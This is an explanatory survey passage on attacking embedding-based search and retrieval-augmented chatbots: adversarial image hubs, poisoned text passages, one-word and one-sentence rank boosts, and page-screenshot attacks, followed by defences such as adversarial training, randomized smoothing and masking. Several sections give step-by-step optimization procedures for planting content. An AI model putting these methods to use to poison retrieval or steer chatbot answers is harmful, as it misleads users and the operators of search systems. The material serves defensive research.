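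A hub can also target one subject, as a car dealer might want. Zhang and colleagues sorted the captions into 1,000 groups by meaning and built hubs aimed at the centers of individual groups. These hubs came first for all of the group's own captions and 8.6% of the others. Hubs built for captions containing a chosen word came first for 28.6% of those captions and 0.2% of the rest. The targeted captions seem to have also been used to build the hubs, which makes the test easier. But when hubs for groups of related captions were built from a sample of the sound recordings instead, they still came first in 96.7% of the searches they targeted.

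The attackers had white-box access in all of these attacks. To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues built hubs on three of their four models and used them against the fourth, with each model serving as the target in turn. The hubs ranked first about 77% of the time on ImageBind and 76% on OpenCLIP-ViT, but at most 0.2% of the time on the other two. ImageBind keeps OpenCLIP-ViT's core image encoder, so in both successful attacks the hubs were built using a model closely related to the target. Transfer between related models is still useful to an attacker whose target builds on a public encoder.

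An attacker without a related model has to query the target repeatedly. Hubs built this way came first in 0.7% to 5% of searches and reached the top ten in 15% to 23%. Even 0.7% of 25,000 captions is 175, more than the strongest natural hub captured with ImageBind.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked an example image-search system from Pinecone, a company that sells a database for embeddings. They built the hubs using OpenCLIP-ViT, while the system used its own variant of CLIP. In photograph-to-photograph searches of the bird collection, the hub ranked first 7.5% of the time and in the top five 31.7% of the time. A random extra photograph would rank in the top five about 2.5% of the time.

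### How much can one passage capture?

A text attacker can aim for the same kind of center. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used HotFlip to write 50-token passages that scored well on average over a set of sample questions. To plant several passages, they grouped questions with similar embeddings and wrote one passage for each group.

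The attack was tested on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, with 2.6 million Wikipedia passages to search. The table shows how often at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for questions the attacker hadn't used.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, with further training on web searches | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
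| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

A single passage captured most of the searches on Contriever and almost none on the other retrievers. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every retriever.

These models rank passages by the dot product, which depends on an embedding's length as well as its direction. If the query and the right passage have embeddings of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, the passage scores 0.8. A planted passage with a cosine of only 0.3 scores 0.9 if its embedding is three times as long. One very long embedding can rank first in many unrelated searches. Cosine similarity removes this advantage by ignoring length. Embedding length can't be the only reason for Contriever's weakness, however,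 since the other four retrievers in the table also use dot products.

Passages built for Natural Questions also captured searches on other subjects. At least one of fifty such passages reached Contriever's top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance. But passages built for one retriever rarely worked on another. The success rate was below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, and zero between unrelated retrievers.

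The attack succeeded less often when the passages had to carry a message. Zhong and colleagues made each passage begin with a fixed sentence about the government poisoning people, and success on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. The fixed sentence takes up part of the passage and pulls its embedding toward the sentence's own subject. The original picture in an image attack also affects the embedding, but the attacker can counteract this by adjusting every pixel while keeping the message readable.

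### What a stronger text attack achieves

HotFlip is a weak search method, so these results may understate the danger. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, introduced the GASLITE attack, which they later included in their TROPT comparison. It keeps the attacker's message and adds 100 tokens to it, as follows:

1. Average the embeddings of the sample queries to get a target, and start with arbitrary tokens.
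2. Make 50 copies of the added text, each with one token changed at random, and average their gradients. This gives a more reliable estimate than the gradient at a single text.
3. Choose 20 positions. At each one, test the 128 most promising tokens on the real model and keep the best.
4. Discard any choice that the tokenizer would split differently once the attacker saves the text.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 rounds.

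Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. The number of searches the attack captured depended mostly on what the attacker targeted.

| What the attacker targets | Planted passages | Searches with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 100%, always in first place |
| Unseen queries on a chosen topic | 10 | more than 50% on average for six of the nine retrievers |
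| Unseen queries on any topic | 1 | 0% for most retrievers |
| Unseen queries on any topic | 100 | 5% to 20% for most retrievers |

A seller often needs to reach only searches about one topic. In another test, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and planted ten passages advertising it. The advertisement alone never reached the top ten for phone-related queries. When they added the optimized text, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2% of the queries that the attacker hadn't seen. The iPhone, which had about 115,000 passages mentioning it or a related term, appeared for 75.0%.

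The same ten-passage method also affected a chatbot that looks up documents before answering. Ben-Tov and Sharif took passages critical of Harry Potter that they had built for web searches and inserted them into the text of the novels. For 65% of questions about him, at least one of these passages was among the three excerpts given to the chatbot, and 35% of the answers became negative. The system had cut the books into new chunks, which often combined a planted passage with ordinary text.

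### Is continuous control the reason images capture more?

One planted image ranked first for 85% of captions, while one GASLITE passage didn't reach the top ten for general web queries on most retrievers. But the image had 5,000 competitors and the passage had 8.8 million. Captions of everyday scenes are also more alike than web searches, which range from medical symptoms to tax forms. These differences would favor the image even if pixels and tokens were equally easy to optimize.

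Ben-Tov and Sharif estimated how much a text attacker loses by having to find real words. They placed vectors exactly at the centers of the query groups, as if the attacker could write a text with any embedding. These vectors maximize only the average score, so others might capture more searches. For ten items aimed at a topic, GASLITE achieved most of these vectors' success on every retriever, so complete control over the embedding would have added relatively little in that test. The remaining obstacle was that ten points can't be closer to every query than all the genuine passages are.

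Text can also benefit from the gap between images and captions. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted text in a collection of 25,000 MS COCO captions and searched it with photographs. Each planted text consisted of a fixed malicious instruction with a few optimized tokens in front. To find the tokens, the attacker needs only the embeddings that the model returns:

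1. Give every token in the vocabulary the same probability at each position.
2. Draw 5,000 sequences of tokens from these probabilities.
3. Put each sequence in front of the instruction and measure its similarity to the query.
4. Take the best 20% of the sequences and raise the probabilities of the tokens they contain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 30 rounds.

With the ViT-B-32 version of OpenCLIP, a handful of tokens was enough:

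| Optimized tokens | Planted text first | Planted text in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

By the earlier estimate, an attacker needs about 15 bits of control to come first among 25,000 random competitors. Five tokens give 78 bits, and this search evidently finds a good enough combination. The test had only 20 photographs, so the true success rate could still be in the high 80s despite the perfect score.

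Chang and colleagues built a separate text for each photograph, so these texts aren't hubs. Their result shows that a text attacker can reach the top of a multimodal index, but not how many searches one text can capture. A direct comparison would build one caption to match the center of many photographs' embeddings and test it on thousands of other photographs, then do the reverse with one photograph and many captions.

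Chang and colleagues attribute their success to the low similarity between photographs and correct captions, which also helps image hubs. Their attacks on text-only retrievers also did better when genuine documents were less similar to the query. On a medical collection where the attack always succeeded, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.64 to the query. On MS MARCO, that average was 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The number of documents in a collection made no visible difference across the 11 collections they tested.

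### Text that a reader might accept

Optimized passages often look strange. One of Ben-Tov and Sharif's added texts begins "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy", which suits the topic but would puzzle a reader. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion can make a smaller edit or write better prose, but these attacks usually target one query at a time.

In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) inserted only one word into a passage. To choose the word, they averaged the query's word vectors and took the vocabulary word closest to the result. For a query about dogs on beaches, it might be "beach". They used the ranking model's gradients to choose where to insert it. The model was a re-ranker, which processes the query and each passage together and reorders 100 results from a keyword search.

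With a re-ranker based on BERT, the best version of the attack raised a passage's rank up to 91% of the time, and the average gain was about 13 places. Passages ranked between about 40 and 80 were the easiest to move, but few people would notice a passage rising from 60th to 47th. Putting the word at the beginning, which requires no gradients, raised the rank in 57% of cases.

The altered passages had a similarity of about 0.97 to the originals, as measured with another text encoder. This suggests their overall meaning survived, but a stray "beach" in the middle of a sentence could still look like a mistake. Not every rise was necessarily an error, since adding a word from the query can make a passage slightly more relevant.

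A complete sentence can do much more. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write one sentence that raises a passage's rank for a given query. They first had a model write candidate sentences, using the query's top five results as examples, and recorded how far each sentence moved the passage in the ranking. They then trained other models on the best sentences and on comparisons between successful and unsuccessful ones. The finished attack, CRAFT, can write a sentence without testing it on the target.

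On MS MARCO, the stronger version added about 20 tokens to each passage, lifting into the top ten 44.5% of passages ranked 51st to 100th and 22.2% of those at the bottom of a list of 1,000. In one example, a passage about business expenses for clergy rose from 72nd to fourth place after CRAFT added a bland opening sentence about checking each section of an income tax return.

The main target was again a re-ranker. When Bigdeli and colleagues tested the same altered passages against an embedding model, the figures fell to 27.6% and 4.6%. These lower figures may be closer to what an attacker could expect against a retriever that compares embeddings, although the sentences weren't written for the model tested.

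One way to look for planted text is to measure its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the words low probability. The table compares the perplexity of planted or altered text with that of ordinary passages from the same tests. Both studies used GPT-2 to measure it.

| Text | Ordinary passages | Planted or altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: optimized tokens before an instruction | 46.6 | 154.1 |
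| The same text with its content repeated once | 46.6 | 14.4 |
| Bigdeli and colleagues: one added sentence | 45.1 | 42.5 |

Repetition makes text easier to predict, so it can help a page pass this check while making the page look odder to a person. CRAFT's sentences don't have that problem. They scored about the same as the originals on automatic tests of grammar and acceptability, and a spam detector flagged them about as often. None of these scores directly measures whether readers would become suspicious.

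Passages aimed at many searches can also pass a perplexity check. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes a method that alters embeddings and turns the result back into text. The passages are nonsense, but a perplexity check has trouble separating them from ordinary ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif added a penalty for high perplexity to GASLITE, and the attack kept most of its success on topic-specific queries after filtering. An attacker can therefore produce a fluent passage for one query, but it would be much harder to produce one that captures thousands of unrelated queries.

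### When the passage is a picture of a page

Some retrievers store documents as pictures. ColPali, introduced in 2024, takes a screenshot of each page and divides it into 1,024 small squares, or patches. This preserves tables, charts and layout, which are easily lost when software extracts the text. A vision-language model gives each patch its own embedding, and the query gets one for each token. The page's score is

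score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th query token and pⱼ is the embedding of the j-th patch. The page's score is the sum of each query token's similarity to its best-matching patch. If the best match for "dog" scores 0.9 and the best match for "beach" scores 0.7, the page scores 1.6, even if the two patches are at opposite ends of the page.

To raise the earlier listing "Sturdy shoes for the city" in the search for "a dog on a beach", the seller had to replace "city" with another word. In a screenshot of the listing, the seller can keep all five words and adjust the pixels in and around them. The score has a gradient with respect to every colour value, so PGD works as it does on a photograph.

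ColPali takes each page as a 448 by 448 pixel image, which has 602,112 colour values. If the page is black text on white and each value can change by at most 8/255, an attacker can only darken the white or lighten the black, so each value has nine possible levels. That gives the attacker about 1.9 million bits of control, compared with about 7,800 from rewriting a 500-token page using a vocabulary of 50,000. Many of the pixel changes will have little effect, but the attacker can make them without changing any of the text.

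White paper has little texture to hide a pattern in. Darkening white by 8 levels creates a contrast of about 3.5%, which people can see under good conditions. But people expect speckles and smudges in a scanned document, so the page may still look ordinary.

*One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) describes attacks on systems that retrieve page images and then have a vision-language model answer from them. The attacker's page has to rank highly and influence the model's answer. One set of white-box tests paired each of three retrievers with three answering models. The retrievers included CLIP-L, a large version of CLIP, and GME, a newer multimodal embedding model.

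| Retriever | Planted page first | Planted page in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 100% | 100% |
| ColPali | 40% to 60% | 80% to 100% |
| GME | 60% to 80% | 100% |

The ranges cover the three answering models. Every rate is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each was measured on very few cases, so the differences between retrievers may be partly due to chance. One version of the attack builds a single page for a group of related queries, with the same answer for all of them. Such a page is closer to a topic-specific hub than to a hub that captures unrelated searches.

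ColPali's separate patch embeddings could make a hub harder or easier to build. The attacker has to find a good match for every token in a query, which is harder than moving one embedding. But different patches can match different words, so no single embedding has to be close to every query. Zhong and colleagues found something similar with ColBERT, a text retriever that scores passages in the same way. Fifty planted passages reached its top 20 for 11.5% of questions when they were 50 tokens long, and for 20.1% at 250 tokens. A screenshot with 1,024 patches might be able to match even more queries, but the ColBERT result doesn't show how well pixel changes could produce those matches.

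An attacker has this control only if they supply the pixels. Someone who uploads a scanned PDF supplies them directly, although resizing and compression may weaken the pattern. If the search engine takes its own screenshot of a web page, the attacker can still put an altered picture on the page, perhaps as a background behind the text.

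## Can training, filtering or other ranking signals remove the weakness of images?

An attacker who supplies the pixels in a product photograph or behind the text of a web page can often change the image's embedding without changing what people see. This weakness may be limited to present models, in which case better training might fix it, or it may be fundamental, meaning that no retriever can both rank ordinary images well and resist such changes.

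### Do so many pixels make images indefensible?

In the weighted-sum model, an aligned perturbation moves the score by εmn, so images with more colour values seem easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this estimate. Before training, designers give a network smaller weights when it has more inputs, so that its signals keep a steady size. The average weight m is then proportional to 1/√n, and the shift in the score grows in proportion to

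ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n

Doubling an image's width and height therefore doubles the shift instead of quadrupling it.

The proof covers untrained networks of most common designs. To test trained networks, the researchers enlarged small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds no information. The networks' sensitivity still grew with √n, although their accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images, slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, but by then accuracy had started to fall. The researchers concluded that the networks are at fault, since higher resolution should make a picture easier to recognize.

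In another group of theories, the weakness comes from the geometry of the images. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a hemisphere and all the points within 0.01 of it cover 50.5% of the surface. In 150,528 dimensions, any region that covers half the sphere, whatever its shape, is within 0.01 of more than 99.9% of the surface. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how little a region can grow when its border moves outward. If a classifier gives a label to at most half of such a sphere, nearly every point with that label is close to a point with a different one.

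Images with colour values from 0 to 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that if a classifier gives a label to at most half of the cube, a random image from that class is misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U measures how tightly the images of the class are clustered. If they are spread evenly over the whole cube, U equals 1 and the probability is over 99.9% at a distance of 1. That distance is small, since changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 2/255 moves the image a distance of 3.04.

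Photographs aren't spread evenly, though, which greatly weakens the theorem's guarantee. Suppose the images of a class filled half the range of each colour value, evenly and independently. U would then be 2 to the power 150,528, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for changes shorter than about 129, the length of a change that moves every value by 85/255. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are so alike that photographs are probably concentrated far more tightly than that. The theorem also guarantees little under the usual ℓ∞ budgets, because a change with a small length can still alter a few pixels a lot.

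Shafahi and colleagues found that the number of pixels alone doesn't determine how easy images are to attack. They proved that enlarging handwritten digits by copying pixels doesn't affect how much each pixel must change to fool the best possible classifier. They also compared enlarged digits with small colour photographs that had almost the same number of values and the same number of categories. The photographs were much easier to attack, even after adversarial training, probably because they are more complex.

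Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first released as *Adversarial Spheres*, linked networks' vulnerability to small changes with their ordinary mistakes. They trained networks to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but PGD still found mistakes an average of 0.18 away from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

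If a network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest mistake can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million gives only 0.23. Making mistakes 100,000 times rarer barely doubles the distance.

But this limit disappears when a network makes no mistakes. A simpler network with enough training data learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. For handwritten digits, the researchers constructed a set of hypothetical mistakes that covered 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had mistakes at an average distance of 1.3, so it could have been much more robust without being more accurate.

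*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that some limits on robustness apply even to classifiers that make no ordinary mistakes. These limits depend on how close together the classes are. If an attacker could turn a dog into a cat within the allowed amount of change, no classifier could be right about both. At 8/255, however, the altered photograph still shows a dog.

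Human vision is the best evidence that a system with high-dimensional input needn't be this fragile. The retina has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells, yet people in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments rarely misclassified images altered by up to 16/255. The comparison somewhat favours people, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so the attacks had to be designed on neural networks and transferred to people. Even so, none of these theories shows that a retriever must respond to changes that people ignore.

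### What adversarial training achieves

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as two nested problems. The attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the defender looks for weights θ that keep even this worst loss low:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here y is the correct label. For each batch of training images, the defender does the following:

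1. Run PGD against the current network to find a damaging perturbation for each image.
2. Add the perturbations but keep the correct labels.
3. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

With ten PGD steps, each update takes about 11 forward and backward passes instead of one, so training costs roughly 11 times as much.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed why training on altered images protects a model against small changes. An attack that can change each pixel by up to ε raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss's gradient, and this training penalizes that sum.

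Accuracy on attacked images has improved steadily but is still far from perfect. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best network scored about 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% by training a much larger network on many synthetic images. Ordinary networks score close to 100% on unaltered photographs. Bartoldson's team estimated that further scaling would level off near 90%, and that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images because some no longer clearly show the original object.

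In 2024, Zeyu Wang and colleagues reached about 71% accuracy under attack at 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 categories. They trained a network of about a billion parameters on ImageNet and about a billion web images. In 2025 they trained a version of CLIP from scratch in a similar way, and its accuracy under attack on ImageNet was about 20 percentage points higher than that of earlier robust versions.

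A retriever can also train without labels. In 2024, Christian Schlarmann and colleagues adjusted CLIP's image encoder so that the embedding of an altered photograph stayed close to the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered one. The text encoder can then remain the same. In their method, the inner problem is to find the perturbation that maximizes

‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder and f is the new one.

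If every embedding has length 1 and no allowed perturbation moves an image's embedding by more than r, the image's cosine with any query can change by at most r. In ImageBind, a caption's cosine with the right photograph is on average about 0.30 higher than with a random one, so training that kept r below 0.30 would stop many attempts to promote an unrelated photograph. It would probably protect less well against attempts to demote the right photograph, because these need a smaller change when another photograph scores almost as high.

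The attacker may also exceed the budget that the defender trained for, for example by using 16/255 against an encoder trained at 4/255. Adversarial training still helps, because strong attacks on robust networks often have to add recognizable features of the target. An advertiser who wants to appear in searches for dogs might have to put something like fur or a muzzle in the picture. People could then see the edits, as they can in text attacks.

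Defenders have also tried cleaning images by compressing them or rebuilding them with a generative model, but Shafahi and colleagues write that attackers soon broke the early versions of these defenses.

### A guarantee for images

High accuracy under attack shows only that the attacks people tried were unsuccessful. A certified defence proves that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, did this for large image classifiers by adding random noise:

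1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
2. Classify each copy and return the most common answer.
3. Estimate a lower bound p on the share of noisy copies that get this answer.

If p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the altered image. A perturbation of length d shifts the cloud by d. In the worst case, the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and the share of copies with the right answer falls from p to

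Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This stays above one half as long as d is below R. A defender who knows nothing else about the classifier cannot prove a larger radius.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Changing every value by 2/255 produces a change of length 3.04, about nine and a half times R. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the guarantee covers only about a fifth of one colour level per value.

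More noise gives a larger radius but makes the picture harder to recognize. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are classified correctly and remain so under any perturbation within the radius.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
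| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

At a limit of 3.0, roughly the length of a 2/255 attack on every pixel, the guarantee held for only 12% of the images. An attacker couldn't necessarily fool the classifier on the other 88%. The guarantee is also stricter than it needs to be for imperceptible attacks, because the limit of 3.0 allows many changes that a 2/255 budget forbids, such as turning three black pixels white.

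The method extends to ranking. Suppose a retriever scores images from 0 to 1 and averages the scores of the noisy copies to get s. A mathematical result that Cohen and colleagues mention implies that a perturbation of length d can raise this average to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + d/σ)

With σ = 0.25 and d = 0.32, an average of 0.5 could rise to at most 0.9. If another item has a fixed score of 0.95, the altered image can't overtake it. But the guarantee covers only images near a given starting point, and an attacker who plants a new image can start anywhere.

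### A guarantee for text

Hiding words at random is the text counterpart of adding noise to colour values. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, classified many masked copies of a text and took a majority vote. If an attacker has changed only a few words, many of the copies hide all of them and are identical to masked copies of the original. For more than half of the short news items tested, the researchers certified that no change to five words would alter the classification.

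Hiding more words makes the guarantee stronger but the classifier less accurate. In tests of this method reported by *MaskPure* (2024), hiding 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and a typical guarantee against changes to one word, while hiding 90% gave 91.1% accuracy and a guarantee against changes to five.

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a re-ranker. It scores many masked copies of each passage against the query and ranks passages by their average scores. The aim is to prove that nobody can move a passage into the top K by replacing up to R of its words.

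Suppose a passage has T words and each masked copy leaves k of them visible. The share of copies that show at least one of the attacker's R words is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from T. The attacker can't affect the other copies. If scores run from 0 to 1, the passage's average score can therefore rise by at most Δ.

For example, let a passage have 60 words, with 54 hidden and six visible in each copy.

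| Words the attacker may replace | Largest possible rise in the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.28 |
| 18 (30% of the passage) | 0.90 |

If the tenth passage has an average score of 0.70 and the eleventh has 0.50, replacing any two words of a lower-ranked passage can't move it into the top ten, but replacing three might. Stopping an attacker who can replace 18 words would require a gap of 0.90, which two neighbouring results will rarely have.

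Liu and colleagues report that they certified more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of the text. This figure needs rechecking because the bound printed in their theorem is too small. It multiplies the possible rise by an extra factor of 1/C(T, k), which is about one in 50 million in the example. Suppose a passage has two words, each masked copy shows one of them, and every copy scores 0. If the attacker replaces one word with another that scores 1 when visible, the average rises to 0.5, but the printed bound allows at most 0.25. Zeng and colleagues' earlier theorem doesn't contain this extra factor.

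The method may still work well in practice. Against a re-ranker based on BERT, attacks that added query words to a passage succeeded 92.9% of the time without the defence, 33.3% with 60% of words masked, and 11.9% with 90% masked. The published table labels these figures as defence success, but the discussion treats them as attack success. Without an attack, masking 60% of words lowered a standard measure of ranking quality on MS MARCO only from 40.4 to 40.3. However, the attack tests used only a few dozen queries, and an attacker who designed words to work in many masked copies might do better.

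Scoring 50 to 200 copies of each passage takes a lot of computation, so a re-ranker can do this only for a short list. A retriever that uses dot products could average the embeddings of the copies once, when it indexes an item, because the average of the query's dot products with the copies equals its dot product with their average embedding. The same method works for noisy copies of images.

### Why the two guarantees have no common scale

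An ℓ2 radius of 0.32 and a limit of two replaced words measure different things. The image guarantee leaves out many changes that people wouldn't notice. The text guarantee covers visible edits that should change the ranking, such as replacing "shoes" with "dogs", but not a paraphrase that changes ten words and keeps the meaning.

Counting the attacker's options isn't a fair way to compare the image and text guarantees either. With a vocabulary of 50,000, replacing two words in a 60-word text gives an attacker about 42 bits of control. Within an ℓ2 radius of 0.32, an attacker can move 6,675 colour values up or down by one level, which gives about 46,000 bits. By this count, the image guarantee rules out far more attacks, but nearly all of them are tiny changes that no sensible attacker would choose.

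RobustMask assumes that the attacker replaces words without changing how many there are, while *CERT-ED* (2024) gives text classifiers a guarantee based on edit distance, which also covers insertions and deletions. Neither image nor text guarantees limit what an attacker can do with an entirely new item.

### When other signals outvote the embedding

Besides the embedding, a search engine can compare the words of a query with a photograph's caption, count links to the page, and consider the reputation of the site or seller. An attack on the pixels doesn't directly change any of these signals.

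One common way to combine rankings is reciprocal rank fusion, which Gordon Cormack and colleagues proposed in 2009. Each item's score is

score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

The sum includes only the lists that contain the item. If an engine combines a list based on image embeddings with a list based on words in captions, an adversarial hub might come first in the image list and be missing from the caption list.

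| Item | Embedding rank | Caption rank | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted image, unrelated caption | 1 | absent | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Ordinary photograph | 10 | 10 | 2/70 = 0.0286 |
| Planted image, forged caption | 1 | 1 | 2/61 = 0.0328 |

The ordinary photograph easily outranks the planted image with an unrelated caption. Any item in the top 61 of both lists outranks it. Fusion also uses ranks rather than the similarities themselves, so an attacker who already holds first place gains nothing by raising the cosine further. With a weighted sum of similarities, a very high cosine could make up for a poor caption.

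This protection depends on enough ordinary items appearing in both lists. If only three do, the planted image can still come fourth. Photographs on a phone often have no captions, and most security footage has none either. A newly uploaded product picture may have no links or sales history. Someone who searches with a photograph provides no words to match, and a query such as "a dog with one white ear" may describe a detail that no caption mentions.

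Adding a second image encoder can help only if the same attack doesn't fool both. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, hubs often transferred between closely related encoders but hardly ever between unrelated ones. But an attacker who knows both encoders can optimize an image against both at once, so two embeddings are less independent than an embedding and a link from a trusted site.

Captions are often the easiest signal to forge, because the person who uploads an image usually writes them. Edemacu and Shokri tested false captions and found that neither comparing images with their captions nor paraphrasing the query did much to stop the attack. On one set of questions, up to 91% of answers from systems that used the retrieved items matched text in the false captions. An attacker who also controls the pixels could move the image's embedding toward the caption's, making the two look even more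 consistent.

Links and reputation usually take more effort to fake, but spammers have long built networks of sites that link to one another. They can also break into a trusted site and put their pages there. On a marketplace, every listing shares the same domain, so a search engine can't judge a particular seller by the domain's reputation. Fake accounts can supply reviews and clicks.

A search engine could show an image only if its caption or source also supported the match. This would block many planted images, but it would also hide genuine photographs that nobody has described, which are the ones people most need an image embedding to find.
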